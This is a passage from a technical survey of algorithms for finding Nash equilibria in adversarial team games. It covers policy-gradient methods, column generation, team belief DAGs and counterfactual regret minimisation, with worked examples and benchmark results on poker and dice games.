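The first method with a polynomial guarantee for this case is IPGmax, short for Independent Policy GradientMax. Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*, designed it for discounted games with finitely many states and actions. Write $x$ for the team members' policies, $y$ for the opponent's policy, and $V(x,y)$ for the expected discounted cost to the team. IPGmax repeats two steps:

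1. The opponent computes a best reply $y$ to the team's current policies. With those policies fixed, this is an ordinary Markov decision process.
2. Each team member calculates how $V$ changes with its own action probabilities, takes a small step that lowers $V$, and adjusts the result so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Members do this independently.

These steps gradually lower the team's worst-case cost $\phi(x) = \max_y V(x,y)$. This function has kinks where the opponent's best reply switches, so its slope is not always defined. The analysis therefore uses a different test of progress. A team policy $\hat x$ is *nearly stationary* if the policy that minimises

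$$\phi(x) + \ell\,\|x-\hat x\|^2$$

is within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $\hat x$. The constant $\ell$ limits how quickly the slopes of $V$ can change. If a nearby policy were much better than $\hat x$, the minimum would be further away. At least one round of IPGmax produces a nearly stationary policy, though not necessarily the last round, and a few rounds picked at random are very likely to include one.

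The opponent's latest best reply may still not form an equilibrium with this policy. In a single period of match-and-evade, suppose both teammates have learned to toss separate fair coins. They succeed with probability $1/4$ whatever the opponent does, so "always 0" is a best reply. But if the opponent always chose 0, either teammate could raise that probability to $1/2$ by always choosing 1. The teammates' policy is part of an equilibrium only if the opponent also tosses a fair coin.

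IPGmax finds this strategy by solving a linear program. The idea comes from writing the team's problem with one constraint for each state $s$ and opponent action $b$:

$$r(s,x,b) + \delta\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,x,b)\,v(s') \;\le\; v(s).$$

Here $r$ is the immediate cost, $P$ gives the transition probabilities, $\delta$ is the discount factor, and $v(s)$ is the team's worst-case cost from state $s$. Each constraint has a *Lagrange multiplier*, which measures how strongly the constraint limits the team. The multipliers act like counts of how often the opponent takes each action in each state, so they can be turned into a strategy. In the match-and-evade example, the multipliers for the opponent's two actions have to be equal, which gives the fair coin. The linear program allows some error because $\hat x$ is only nearly stationary.

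The two policies form an approximate Nash equilibrium. This extends von Stengel and Koller's result for one-shot games, which started from the team's best possible guarantee. IPGmax needs only a policy that small changes cannot improve much, and it works when the state changes over time.

### What the guarantee costs

IPGmax runs for

$$T = \frac{512\,S^8 D^4\left(\sum_k A_k + B\right)^4}{\varepsilon^4(1-\delta)^{12}}$$

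rounds. There are $S$ states, member $k$ has $A_k$ actions, and the opponent has $B$. The coefficient $D$ is large if play can visit some state much more often than the game starts there. Every state must have some chance of being the starting state.

The formula contains the sum of the members' action counts, not their product. If a team grows from ten players to twenty and every player, including the opponent, has five actions, the increase in the sum makes $T$ about 13 times larger, while the number of joint actions grows almost ten-million-fold.

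The bound is still far too large to use as a running time. For match-and-evade, which has two states and six individual actions, it is at least $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ rounds with a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies this by 16, and raising the discount factor to 0.99 multiplies it by a trillion. The theorem is valuable because it shows that the number of rounds grows polynomially rather than exponentially.

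IPGmax also requires information about the game, because its linear program uses the costs and transition probabilities that the opponent faces. Calculating these can take exponential time when the team is large. Kalogiannis and colleagues assume that the algorithm can obtain them efficiently.

### Learning from experience

*Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) presents a later method, ISPNG, that does not need the linear program. Players learn from repeated play, and each sees only the state and its own reward. The method relies on *hidden concavity*, meaning that the opponent's problem looks difficult when written in terms of action probabilities but becomes simple when written in other variables.

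Suppose the opponent enters a street with probability $p$ and, once there, collects a reward of 1 with probability $q$. Its expected reward is $pq$, which is not concave. "Never enter, never collect" earns 0 and "always enter, always collect" earns 1, but averaging their probabilities gives $p = q = 1/2$ and a reward of $1/4$. If we instead describe each policy by how often the opponent collects, the reward equals that frequency. Averaging the two policies' frequencies gives $1/2$, which a policy with $p = 1/2$ and $q = 1$ achieves.

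In general, let $\lambda(s,b)$ be the expected discounted number of times the opponent takes action $b$ in state $s$. For a fixed team policy, $V$ is linear in $\lambda$, and every $\lambda$ the opponent can achieve corresponds to one policy. But the set of achievable $\lambda$ depends on the team's policy, because the team also affects which states come up. Much of the proof deals with this dependence.

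ISPNG subtracts a small penalty $\tfrac{\nu}{2}\|\lambda\|^2$ from the opponent's objective, which makes the best reply unique and removes the sudden switches. In one period of match-and-evade, suppose both teammates choose 1 with probability 0.51. Without the penalty, the opponent's best reply is to choose 1 every time. With $\nu = 0.1$, it chooses 1 with probability 0.6. Each teammate then does better by choosing 1 less often, which moves the team back towards probability 0.5. If the teammates already choose 1 with probability 0.5, the opponent's penalised best reply is to do the same, so no separate program is needed to find it.

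The opponent learns its reply from samples while the team's policies stay fixed. Each team member then estimates its own gradient from further samples and takes one step. The members cannot see the opponent's actions, so they cannot calculate the effect of the penalty exactly, but a small $\nu$ keeps the resulting error small. The numbers of steps and samples are polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the same kinds of quantities as for IPGmax.

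The players need to communicate only to take turns. Taking turns is still a strong requirement, because the opponent must nearly finish learning before the team takes its next small step. Kalogiannis and colleagues leave open whether the two sides could update together at different speeds. For one-against-one games, *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) uses hidden concavity to prove that alternating gradient steps can reach an approximate equilibrium.

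### Two teams that never settle

The opponent's problem loses this structure when the opponent is also a team whose members randomise independently. *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2021) shows how simple methods can then fail, even in a game with one state.

Each team has two members, who choose heads or tails. The game resembles Schulman and Vazirani's contest between unanimous and divided teams, but beating a divided team is worth only $\omega$, a number between 0 and 1. Team A receives the following payoff from Team B:

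| | Team B both heads | Team B divided | Team B both tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A both heads | $1$ | $\omega$ | $-1$ |
| Team A divided | $-\omega$ | $0$ | $-\omega$ |
| Team A both tails | $-1$ | $\omega$ | $1$ |

Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the amounts by which Team A's members' probabilities of heads exceed $1/2$, and define $b_1$ and $b_2$ in the same way for Team B. Team A's expected payoff is

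$$U = (a_1+a_2)(b_1+b_2) + 2\omega(a_1a_2 - b_1b_2).$$

The only Nash equilibrium is for all four players to toss fair coins. It is not a team Nash equilibrium, because Team A's members could raise their payoff from 0 to $\omega/2$ by both switching to heads.

In *gradient descent-ascent*, every player repeatedly moves its probability a little in the direction that improves its own payoff. With step size $\eta$, the team totals $s = a_1+a_2$ and $r = b_1+b_2$ change as follows:

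$$s' = s + 2\eta(\omega s + r), \qquad r' = r + 2\eta(\omega r - s).$$

The terms with $r$ in the first equation and $s$ in the second make play rotate, because Team A tries to match Team B while Team B tries to differ. The terms with $\omega$ push play outwards, because each member gains by leaning the same way as its teammate. Differences between teammates shrink, but each step multiplies the distance of $(s,r)$ from equilibrium by

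$$\sqrt{(1+2\eta\omega)^2 + 4\eta^2}.$$

With $\omega = 1/2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the distance grows by 11.8 per cent per step, or about fiftyfold in 35 steps. Once the probabilities reach their bounds, the teams keep switching between heads and tails in response to each other.

Two common variants try to anticipate the rotation. The *optimistic* method uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one. The *extragradient* method takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and uses it to move from the original position. Applying their update rules to this game with $\eta = 0.1$ gives these changes in the distance per step:

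| Method | $\omega = 0$ | $\omega = 1/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent | grows 2.0% | grows 11.8% |
| Optimistic | shrinks 2.1% | grows 9.8% |
| Extragradient | shrinks 1.9% | grows 9.7% |

The variants work when $\omega = 0$, because rotation is then the only problem, but they cannot counteract the outward push between teammates. Kalogiannis and colleagues prove that for small enough step sizes, all three methods, and an optimistic method that multiplies probabilities instead of adding to them, have probability zero of settling from a random starting point.

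Averaging play over time does not reliably fix this either. In a version of the game with slightly different payoffs, the averages of all four methods settled at points that were not Nash equilibria. Anagnostides and colleagues explain these failures by the PPAD-completeness of two-against-two games.

### Steadying the spiral

The 2021 paper also proposes a remedy from control theory. Alongside the current strategies $z$, the players keep a slowly moving estimate $\theta$ of where play should settle. If $g(z)$ contains the players' usual gradient steps, the simplest version is

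$$z' = z + \eta\,g(z) - \eta\kappa(z-\theta), \qquad \theta' = \theta + \eta p(z-\theta).$$

The term with $\kappa$ pulls play towards the estimate, while the estimate slowly follows play. Each player can update its own part of $z$ and $\theta$ separately. The method can stop only where $z = \theta$ and the original gradient steps have also stopped, so it creates no false equilibria.

In the heads-and-tails game, $\kappa$ must lie between $2\omega$ and $2\omega + 2/\omega$, or between 1 and 5 when $\omega = 1/2$. If $\kappa$ is too small, the pull cannot overcome the outward push, and if it is too large, play follows the estimate so closely that both spiral outwards together. Within this range, play converges if $p$ and $\eta$ are small enough and the players start close to the equilibrium.

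This guarantee is only local. The simple version also requires unstable movements around the equilibrium to rotate fast enough relative to their outward growth, so it does not cover an equilibrium from which play moves away in a straight line. A more general version replaces $\kappa$ and $p$ with matrices. Suitable matrices exist for any equilibrium where the matrix of second derivatives is invertible, but choosing them may require knowing the equilibrium in advance, and the players may no longer be able to update separately.

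### Learning dynamics from 2025 and 2026

More recent guarantees mostly cover games in which teams do not face each other in this way. Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, study players who see only the state and their own payoffs. Each player quickly updates estimates of what its actions earn, shifts its policy more slowly towards the best action, and updates its estimates of the states' long-run values more slowly still. The players reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in one-against-one zero-sum games and in games with a single team and no opponent, but the proof does not cover a team facing an opponent. The approximation error is proportional to how often the players experiment with random actions.

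Even with only one player on each side, learning from a single continuous run of play can be slow. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) targets an error in the players' current strategies, rather than in their averages over time, that shrinks roughly as $t^{-1/4}$ after $t$ steps. At that rate, halving the error would take about 16 times as many steps. The paper also assumes that play can get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time, whatever stationary policies the players use.

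Two competing teams can learn an equilibrium together under stronger assumptions about their payoffs. In *Diffusion Stochastic Learning Over Adaptive Competing Networks* (2025), members of two networks keep their strategies close to their own team's average and infer the other team's strategy. The algorithms provably converge to a Nash equilibrium under assumptions that also make it unique. Uniqueness alone would not guarantee convergence, since the heads-and-tails game also has a unique Nash equilibrium.

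Symmetry among teammates can reduce the computation, but it does not guarantee convergence. In *DelAC*, Lee and Hung (2026) study teams of interchangeable members, whose payoffs depend only on how many members of each team choose each action. Two teams of ten with five actions per player have about 95 trillion combinations of individual actions but only about a million combinations of counts. Their method estimates the long-run payoffs, solves for an equilibrium in which teammates use the same mixed action, and trains one policy per team to imitate it. They prove that such an equilibrium exists in the one-stage games the method solves, but their evidence for the learning method itself comes from simulations, in which it did much better than many existing algorithms.

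Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that *uncoupled* learning dynamics, in which a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs, cannot guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in all games. Their theorem does not by itself rule out convergence in zero-sum games between teams, because a player who knows its own payoff function in such a game also knows everyone else's.

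### Reaching an equilibrium that is worth little

A method that always finds a Nash equilibrium may still earn the team far less than its best coordinated strategy would. If both teammates start match-and-evade by always choosing 0, their gradients are zero once the opponent replies with 0. IPGmax then stays at this equilibrium, where the team earns 0, although the teammates could guarantee 3.45 by using a shared coin.

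That trap requires an unlucky starting point, but others are harder to avoid. The two cars from earlier earn 2 by meeting in the north and 1 by meeting in the south. A car gains by going north more often only if its teammate goes north with probability above $1/3$. If both start below $1/3$, gradient steps take them to the south. *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (2023) notes that methods guaranteed only to reach some equilibrium can perform arbitrarily poorly, even for a single team.

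Occasional mistakes can help a team escape a poor equilibrium. In *log-linear learning*, one member at a time reconsiders its action while the others repeat theirs. That member usually picks the best reply to its teammates' latest actions, but sometimes picks a worse one. The two cars can therefore leave the south by accident, and they are less likely to leave the north because a mistake there reduces their payoff more. According to *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026), combining this rule with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of actions, gives nearly efficient results for a single team in a stochastic game.

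### Learning to respond as a team

Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2024), in *Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games*, extend log-linear learning to games with opposing teams. Their method, Team-FP, draws on *fictitious play*, in which players respond to the average of their opponents' past behaviour. The member who reconsiders looks at its teammates' latest actions and at how often each opposing team has used each joint action. It then chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{u/\tau}$, where $u$ is its expected payoff and $\tau$ controls how often it makes mistakes.

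In the heads-and-tails game, suppose Team B's members have both chosen heads half the time and both chosen tails the other half. Team A's expected payoff is then 0 if its members agree and $-\omega$ if they differ. With $\omega = 1/2$ and $\tau = 0.1$, a member whose teammate last chose heads also chooses heads with probability 0.993. If beliefs stay fixed, Team A's members agree 99.3 per cent of the time in the long run, split equally between heads and tails. A shared coin would produce almost the same frequencies.

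Donmez and colleagues prove that the average joint play approaches a team Nash equilibrium in repeated zero-sum games between two teams and in some games with more teams. In the long run, the teams' possible gains from deviating add up to at most $\tau\log|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of the players' joint actions. For the heads-and-tails game with $\tau = 0.1$, this bound is about 0.28. A smaller $\tau$ tightens the bound, but a team then escapes a poor joint action by accident less often. The theorem does not bound how long convergence takes.

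In simulations with two teams of four, Team-FP came close to a team Nash equilibrium, while ordinary smoothed fictitious play and a standard method called multiplicative weights did not. Teams converged faster if their members acted as one player, and somewhat faster if they acted in pairs.

There is less evidence for games with a changing state. Donmez and colleagues extended Team-FP to such games by having each player also learn the long-run value of every joint action in every state. In a simulated game with two teams of two, two states and ten stages, the possible gains from deviating fell close to zero, but there is no proof that this always happens. The tables of values also grow exponentially with team size, a problem that separate policies were meant to avoid.

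A team can also be predictable from one stage to the next even when its long-run frequencies are right. If both members of Team A have just chosen heads, they will almost certainly choose heads again. An opponent who responds only to long-run averages ignores this, but one who watches the latest choices could play tails and win until Team A's beliefs adjust. Team A would avoid this pattern if its members followed a hidden shared coin, tossed afresh at every stage.

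## How are joint strategies computed when teammates see different things?

When teammates have private observations, each must choose an action based on what it has seen so far, so a table with one mixed action per state is no longer enough. If the horizon, states, observations and actions are all finite, one can write out every possible course of play as a *game tree*. At each node, either chance picks a state or an observation, or a player picks an action. Players who act simultaneously appear one after another, but *information sets*, which group the nodes a player cannot tell apart, prevent the later player from reacting to the earlier one.

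Unrolling a stochastic game in this way takes a lot of computation. In the attack-and-defence game, the signaller and the defender each have two actions and the attacker has three, so each stage has 12 joint actions. Over 15 stages there are up to $12^{15}$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{16}$, possible records of actions, before counting the moves of chance. Methods that work on the tree therefore suit games that are short or have few actions, and researchers mostly test them on small card and dice games.

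### One player who keeps forgetting

Carminati and colleagues turn each team into a single player by assigning all its members' decisions in the game tree to that player. The player has *imperfect recall* because it forgets what one member saw when another member moves. When it draws a pure strategy at random, the team members are randomising jointly, so an equilibrium between two such players is a TMECor. One can also turn any player with imperfect recall into a team by giving each information set to a different member.

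Carminati and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. Chance draws 0 or 1 with equal probability and shows it to one team member, the sender, who announces 0 or 1 to everyone. The other member, the receiver, and a single opponent then each guess which number was drawn. The team wins 1 if the receiver is right and the opponent is wrong, and loses 1 otherwise.

Suppose the teammates randomise independently. After a given announcement, let $q$ be the probability that the number is 1, and let $s$ be the probability that the receiver guesses 1. The team wins with probability $qs$ if the opponent guesses 0 and $(1-q)(1-s)$ if the opponent guesses 1. As in match-and-evade, the smaller of these is at most $1/4$, so the team can guarantee only $1/4 - 3/4 = -1/2$. If the teammates share a coin flip that the opponent can't see, the sender can tell the truth on heads and lie on tails, and the receiver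 can decode the announcement. The receiver is then always right and the opponent is right half the time, so the value of the game is 0.

Treating a team as one player requires teammates to have identical payoffs. Zhang (2026), in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, shows how this can fail when their payoffs differ. Suppose two allies can each yield or dare. They get 6 each if both yield and nothing if both dare. If only one dares, that ally gets 7 and the other gets 2. A single player maximizing their total would have both yield, for 12, but each ally would then rather dare and get 7. The best total they can reach with a mediator whose advice neither wants to disobey is 10.5.

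### Why ordinary linear programming fails

For two opponents with perfect recall, a linear program about as large as the tree finds an equilibrium. Its variables are the probabilities $r(h)$ that a player's own actions allow play to reach node $h$, leaving out chance and the opponent. If we try the same for a team, the variables must satisfy

$$
\begin{aligned}
r(\text{start}) &= 1,\\
r(ha) &= r(h) &&\text{if someone outside the team moves at } h,\\
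r(h) &= \textstyle\sum_a r(ha) &&\text{if the team moves at } h,\\
r(ha)\,r(h') &= r(h'a)\,r(h) &&\text{if the member moving cannot tell } h \text{ from } h'.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $ha$ is the node that follows $h$ after action $a$. The last condition requires the member to take each action with the same probability at both nodes. A player with perfect recall must have taken the same actions on the way to $h$ and $h'$, so $r(h) = r(h')$ and the condition reduces to the linear equation $r(ha) = r(h'a)$. For a team, $r(h)$ and $r(h')$ can differ. For example, if the sender announces 0 at both nodes, but the number is 0 at $h$ and 1 at $h'$, then $r(h)$ and $r(h')$ depend on how often the sender lies about each number. The condition then still contains products of variables, so the program is not linear.

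Keeping the products would also rule out the team's best strategy. "Tell the truth and believe it" and "lie and reverse it" each satisfy all four conditions. In an equal mixture, $r(h) = r(h') = 1/2$, and the receiver always guesses 0 at $h$ and never at $h'$. The mixture therefore violates the last condition for the guess 0, because the left-hand side is $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$ and the right-hand side is 0.

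Without the last condition, the linear program allows strategies that the team can't carry out. Suppose the sender can make only one announcement, so the receiver learns nothing and the game is worth $-1/2$. The program without the condition still has a solution in which the receiver always guesses right, giving a value of 0. That value would be correct if the teammates could talk privately during play. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* shows that linear programming solves that case in polynomial time.

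For a TMECor, the correct set consists of exactly the mixtures of the team's pure plans. Linear constraints can describe this set, but there may be exponentially many, and researchers do not know them in general.

### Adding one joint plan at a time

In 2017 Andrea Celli and Nicola Gatti avoided describing the whole set. Their method, *column generation*, keeps a short list of joint plans and extends it only when a new plan would help:

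1. Start with an opponent who chooses at random, and find the team's best joint plan against it.
2. Find an equilibrium of the smaller game in which the team can mix only the plans on its list, while the opponent can use any strategy.
3. Find the team's best joint plan against the opponent's strategy in that equilibrium.
4. If this plan does better than the current mixture, add it to the list and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

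In the sender–receiver game, the first plan might be for the sender to tell the truth and the receiver to believe it. The opponent's best reply is to believe the announcement too, so the team loses 1 every time. Against that reply, the team's best plan is for the sender to lie and the receiver to reverse the announcement, so the method adds this plan. An equal mixture of the two plans earns 0. The opponent's equilibrium strategy now ignores the announcement, and no joint plan earns more than 0 against it, so the method stops after using two of the team's 16 plans.

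Celli and Gatti prove that there is always a TMECor that uses at most as many joint plans as the opponent has *sequences*. A sequence is a list of the opponent's own moves on the way to some point in the game. Three-player Kuhn poker is a simplified poker game in which each player gets one card. With 12 card ranks, the opponent has 97 sequences. The team has 96 information sets with two actions each, so it has up to $2^{96}$ joint plans, but 97 are enough.

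Finding the right plans in step 3 is NP-hard, and Celli and Gatti do it with an integer program, which has variables that must be 0 or 1. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can even guarantee more than $7/8$ of the best payoff in every tree of depth 3, or more than $(7/8)^{10}$, about 26 per cent, in every tree of depth 30. In Celli and Gatti's 2017 experiments on random three-player games, column generation could solve trees with more than 2,000 endings within an hour.

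In *fictitious team play*, which Gabriele Farina and co-authors proposed in 2018, the team and the opponent repeatedly respond to each other's average past play. This approaches a TMECor in the limit but provides no certificate that it has reached one.

Farina, Celli and colleagues (2020), in *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies*, made column generation much faster by adding *semi-randomised* plans, in which one teammate follows a fixed rule and the other randomises. A single such plan can replace many pure plans on the list. To find each new plan, they first try an ordinary linear program and use an integer program only if that fails. In one version of Leduc poker, which has a second betting round and a shared card, they needed the integer program for only 48 of 1,280 plans.

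In tests on three-rank Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes, the 2017 method took almost 30 minutes. Fictitious team play took two hours to get within 10 per cent of the best value and did not get within 1 per cent in six hours. The new method found the optimum in 1.3 seconds.

Farina and colleagues also found that a team often needs only a few semi-randomised plans to reach or approach the optimum. In Goofspiel, a team earns 0.239 with one plan and the optimal 0.253 with two. In Leduc poker with three ranks and the opponent moving last, it earns 0.184, 0.245 and 0.282 with one, two and three plans, compared with an optimum of 0.293. A team could therefore get most of the benefit of shared randomness by memorising a few plans.

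Goofspiel needs no search over plans, because a known, polynomial-size set of linear constraints describes the team's strategies exactly. The same is true of every *triangle-free* game. The test for this property considers any two situations that one teammate can face after making the same moves, and any two such situations for the other teammate. The game is triangle-free if at most two of the four pairings consist of situations that can occur in the same course of play. The sender–receiver game fails the test because either announcement can follow either number. The versions of Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and liar's dice in the experiments also fail it.

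Later work further improved column generation. *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (2020) proves that a related version stops after finitely many steps, even though it searches an infinite set of strategies. *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (2022) reports a version that runs more than ten times faster than Farina and colleagues' version in some games.

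### A coordinator who never forgets

*Public Information Representation for Adversarial Team Games* (2022) belongs to a second line of work, which changes the game instead of listing plans. It replaces the team with a coordinator who knows only the information that all members share and gives each member a prescription. The coordinator has perfect recall, so methods for ordinary two-player games apply again.

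In 2026 Carminati and colleagues gave a general form of this conversion, which they call the *belief game*. A *belief* here is a set of nodes that the coordinator cannot yet tell apart, with no probabilities attached. In the sender–receiver game, the coordinator starts with a belief containing both numbers and has four prescriptions for the sender: tell the truth, lie, always announce 0 or always announce 1. Suppose everyone then hears 0. If the prescription was to tell the truth, the coordinator's new belief contains only 0. If it was to lie, the belief contains only 1, and if it was to always announce 0, the belief still contains both.

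The opponent hears the announcement but does not see the prescription. The coordinator can therefore choose randomly between truth and lies and still know what the announcement means. This has the same effect as the shared coin. In the real game, the members make the coordinator's random choices together before play.

Every joint plan in the original game corresponds to exactly one pure strategy in the belief game, with the same payoff, so an equilibrium of the belief game gives a TMECor of the original game.

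The belief game can be enormous, partly because it records how the coordinator reached each belief. Suppose the players repeat the sender–receiver game for up to ten rounds, but continue after a round only if the number, the announcement and both guesses were all 0. Everyone then knows how each earlier round ended, but the sender's prescription in that round could have been either to tell the truth or to always announce 0. The coordinator remembers which it was, so each prescription leads to a separate copy of the rest of the game. The number of copies doubles with each round, so the belief game contains $2^9 = 512$ copies of the tenth round, even though the earlier prescriptions no longer matter.

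### Merging equal beliefs

*Team Belief DAG* (Zhang, Farina and Sandholm, 2022) introduced the *team belief DAG*, which merges these copies. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is like a tree except that several paths may lead to the same point. If two histories of prescriptions lead to the same belief, the coordinator's options and their consequences are the same from then on, so the graph stores them once. In the repeated game, where only one ending leads to another round, the graph needs only one copy of each round. Its size therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the belief game grows exponentially. An algorithm can build the graph directly from the original tree without first constructing the belief game.

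The strategies on this graph again satisfy linear constraints. At each decision point, the total probability of the incoming paths must equal the total probability of the outgoing prescriptions. These constraints give a convex description of exactly the strategies the team can carry out, which the ordinary linear program lacked.

The 2026 construction by Carminati and colleagues also keeps the beliefs as small as possible. Suppose teammates might later confuse node C with D, or D with E, but never C with E. Earlier constructions always kept the three together in one *public state*. But if the team's own plan rules out D, the coordinator can distinguish C from E and choose prescriptions for them separately. With 100 prescriptions for each, it then considers 200 options rather than 10,000 pairs. In one family of artificial games, the graph had about 1,000 edges with this refinement and 30 million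 without it.

### What makes the graph large

For a tree with $|\mathcal H|$ nodes and at most $b$ actions at each, the number of edges in a team's graph is at most

$$|\mathcal H|\,(b+1)^{k+1}.$$

The *information complexity* $k$ measures how different the teammates' information can be. At each point in the game, it counts the information sets that the members may have passed through most recently, given what the whole team knows. For each of these sets, the coordinator needs to remember either that the team's plan never reaches it or which of the $b$ actions the plan takes there, so there are at most $(b+1)^k$ combinations.

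In the sender–receiver game, the sender has two of these information sets, one for each number, and the receiver has one after an announcement, so $k = 3$. The formula gives $3^3 = 27$ combinations, but only 8 occur because the plan always reaches all three sets. If $k = 1$, all teammates have the same information and the coordinator has nothing extra to track.

When all actions are public and each player has one private card, $k$ is at most the number of teammates times the number of possible cards, which can still be far too many. In Texas hold'em with two teams of two, each player has one of 1,326 possible hands, so the bound on $k$ is 2,652. Even with only two actions, this gives $3^{2652}$, a number with 1,266 digits.

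The number of actions matters less if the coordinator can remember all the team's past actions. One can then replace a choice among many actions with a series of two-way choices without increasing $k$. With ten actions and $k = 6$, this reduces the factor $(b+1)^k$ from about 1.8 million to 729, while the tree grows only by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of actions.

### Minimising regret

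Even a linear program over the graph may be too large to solve directly, so Zhang and colleagues use *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), a standard method for two-player poker. The two coordinators play each other many times. At each decision point, a coordinator keeps a running total of its *regret* for each option, which is how much more it would have earned by always choosing that option. In a common version, it then picks randomly among the options with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regret.

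For example, suppose the sender tells the truth, the receiver believes it, and the opponent does too. The team loses 1, but would have won 1 by lying and reversing the announcement, so its regret for not doing so rises by 2. It lies more in the next rounds, and the opponent adjusts in turn. Their current strategies may keep moving, but their averages approach an equilibrium. If $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the average strategies after $T$ rounds, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two sides' total regrets, and $u$ is the maximising team's payoff, then

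$$\max_x u(x,\bar y) - \min_y u(\bar x,y) = \frac{R_1+R_2}{T}.$$

The left-hand side adds up what the two sides could gain by deviating. Carminati and colleagues bound it by a multiple of $|\mathcal H|\sqrt{k\log b/T}$, so halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many rounds. Averaging could fail in the heads-and-tails game because teammates who randomise separately, unlike the coordinators, cannot play every mixture of their joint plans.

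CFR produces the same strategies on the graph as it would on the belief game, but the work in each round is proportional to the number of edges in the graph.

### Results on poker and dice games

In 2026 Carminati and colleagues compared a fast version of CFR on the graph with the 2022 version of column generation. In the games below, a team of two faces one opponent. The times include building the graph and reaching an error of $10^{-4}$, and a dash means the computation ran out of time or memory.

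| Game | Nodes in the tree | $k$ | Nodes in the belief game | Edges in the team's graph | Time with the graph | Time with column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 8 ranks | 8,401 | 16 | 618 million | 15.6 million | 1 min 38 s | 0.3 s |
| Kuhn poker, 12 ranks | 33,001 | 24 | – | – | – | 1.4 s |
| Leduc poker, 3 ranks, 1 bet per round | 12,688 | 6 | 1.3 million | 49,005 | 0.5 s | 46 s |
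| Leduc poker, 5 ranks, 1 bet per round | 98,606 | 10 | 1.8 billion | 3.5 million | 21 s | 28 min |
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, 5 bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 178 million | 4.2 million | 43 s | over 6 h |
| Liar's dice, 4-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | – | 13.7 million | 2 min 31 s | 3 h 19 min |

The size of the tree is a poor predictor of which method will work. The graph method solves the largest tree in the table in under a minute because the game has only two card ranks, which leaves teammates little to be uncertain about. Kuhn poker with 12 ranks has a tree about one fortieth of that size, but the coordinator has to track 12 possible cards for each of two teammates, and the graph no longer fits in 60 gigabytes of memory. Column generation works well with many private cards, but less well as the number of information sets grows, because the number of joint plans grows exponentially with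 it.

Column generation itself had become much faster on Kuhn poker with 12 ranks. In tests by Farina and colleagues, their method took 17 seconds, while the 2017 method had not finished after six hours. The 1.4 seconds in the table were measured on a different computer, so not all of that improvement is due to the algorithm.

Unlike the column-generation program in this comparison, the graph method can also handle games in which both sides are teams. It solved a two-against-two version of Leduc poker with 159,001 nodes in about 3 seconds and a three-against-three version of liar's dice with 524,225 nodes in 15 seconds, again to an error of $10^{-4}$.

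### How this coordinator differs from the one in control theory

Carminati and colleagues trace their use of beliefs and prescriptions to the work of Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis on a single cooperative team. The two approaches differ mainly in what counts as a belief.

In the zero-sum games of Kartik and colleagues, a belief is a probability distribution, and updating it can require knowing the opponents' prescriptions. On a game tree, the coordinator needs only the set of nodes that are still possible given its team's prescriptions and information. The opponents' probabilities affect the payoffs that CFR uses to adjust the strategy, but not the beliefs. Team members can therefore always work out the current belief during play.

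This removes the problem in the parking game, where the searcher's coordinator could see the probability with which the rival had parked in the north, but the real searcher could not. On the tree, the searcher's belief contains both streets, and in equilibrium the searcher searches each with probability 1/2.

The tree coordinator can also use information that the opponents lack, and it draws the members' prescriptions jointly. In both respects it resembles the coordinators of Tang and colleagues more than those of Kartik and colleagues.

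The drawback of the graph method is that each node represents a whole history. In the attack-and-defence game, a belief as Kartik and colleagues define it covers only four current states, however many stages have passed. But the graph method has finitely many beliefs, so it does not have to approximate a value function between sampled beliefs.

### Solving the rest of the game during play

Programs for large two-player poker games compute a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then work out a finer one for the remaining part once play reaches it. This is called *subgame solving*. Carminati and colleagues list a version for teams as future work, along with ways to simplify large games and to combine the graph with column generation.

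The belief game is a natural starting point for subgame solving because the coordinator has perfect recall. But a real team has no coordinator to announce the new strategy, so each member would have to run the same computation from the team's shared information, using the same hidden random numbers. Otherwise, the members could follow different plans.

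## How close do trained neural-network teams come to equilibrium?

Google Research Football is a simulator in which two teams play matches of 3,000 steps. If each of a team's four players has 19 possible actions, the team has $19^4 = 130{,}321$ joint actions at every step. No computer can write out the full game tree, so the exact methods used for card and dice games do not apply. Researchers instead train neural networks to play and then test how far the trained teams' play is from an equilibrium.

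### Measuring the distance

The usual measure is *exploitability*. Suppose Team 1 maximises the payoff $u$, Team 2 minimises it, and their current joint strategies are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. Then

$$e(\mu_1,\mu_2) = \max_{\mu} u(\mu,\mu_2) - \min_{\mu} u(\mu_1,\mu).$$

Regret minimisation on game trees reduces this same sum of possible gains from deviating. The sum is zero exactly when the strategies form a TMECor.

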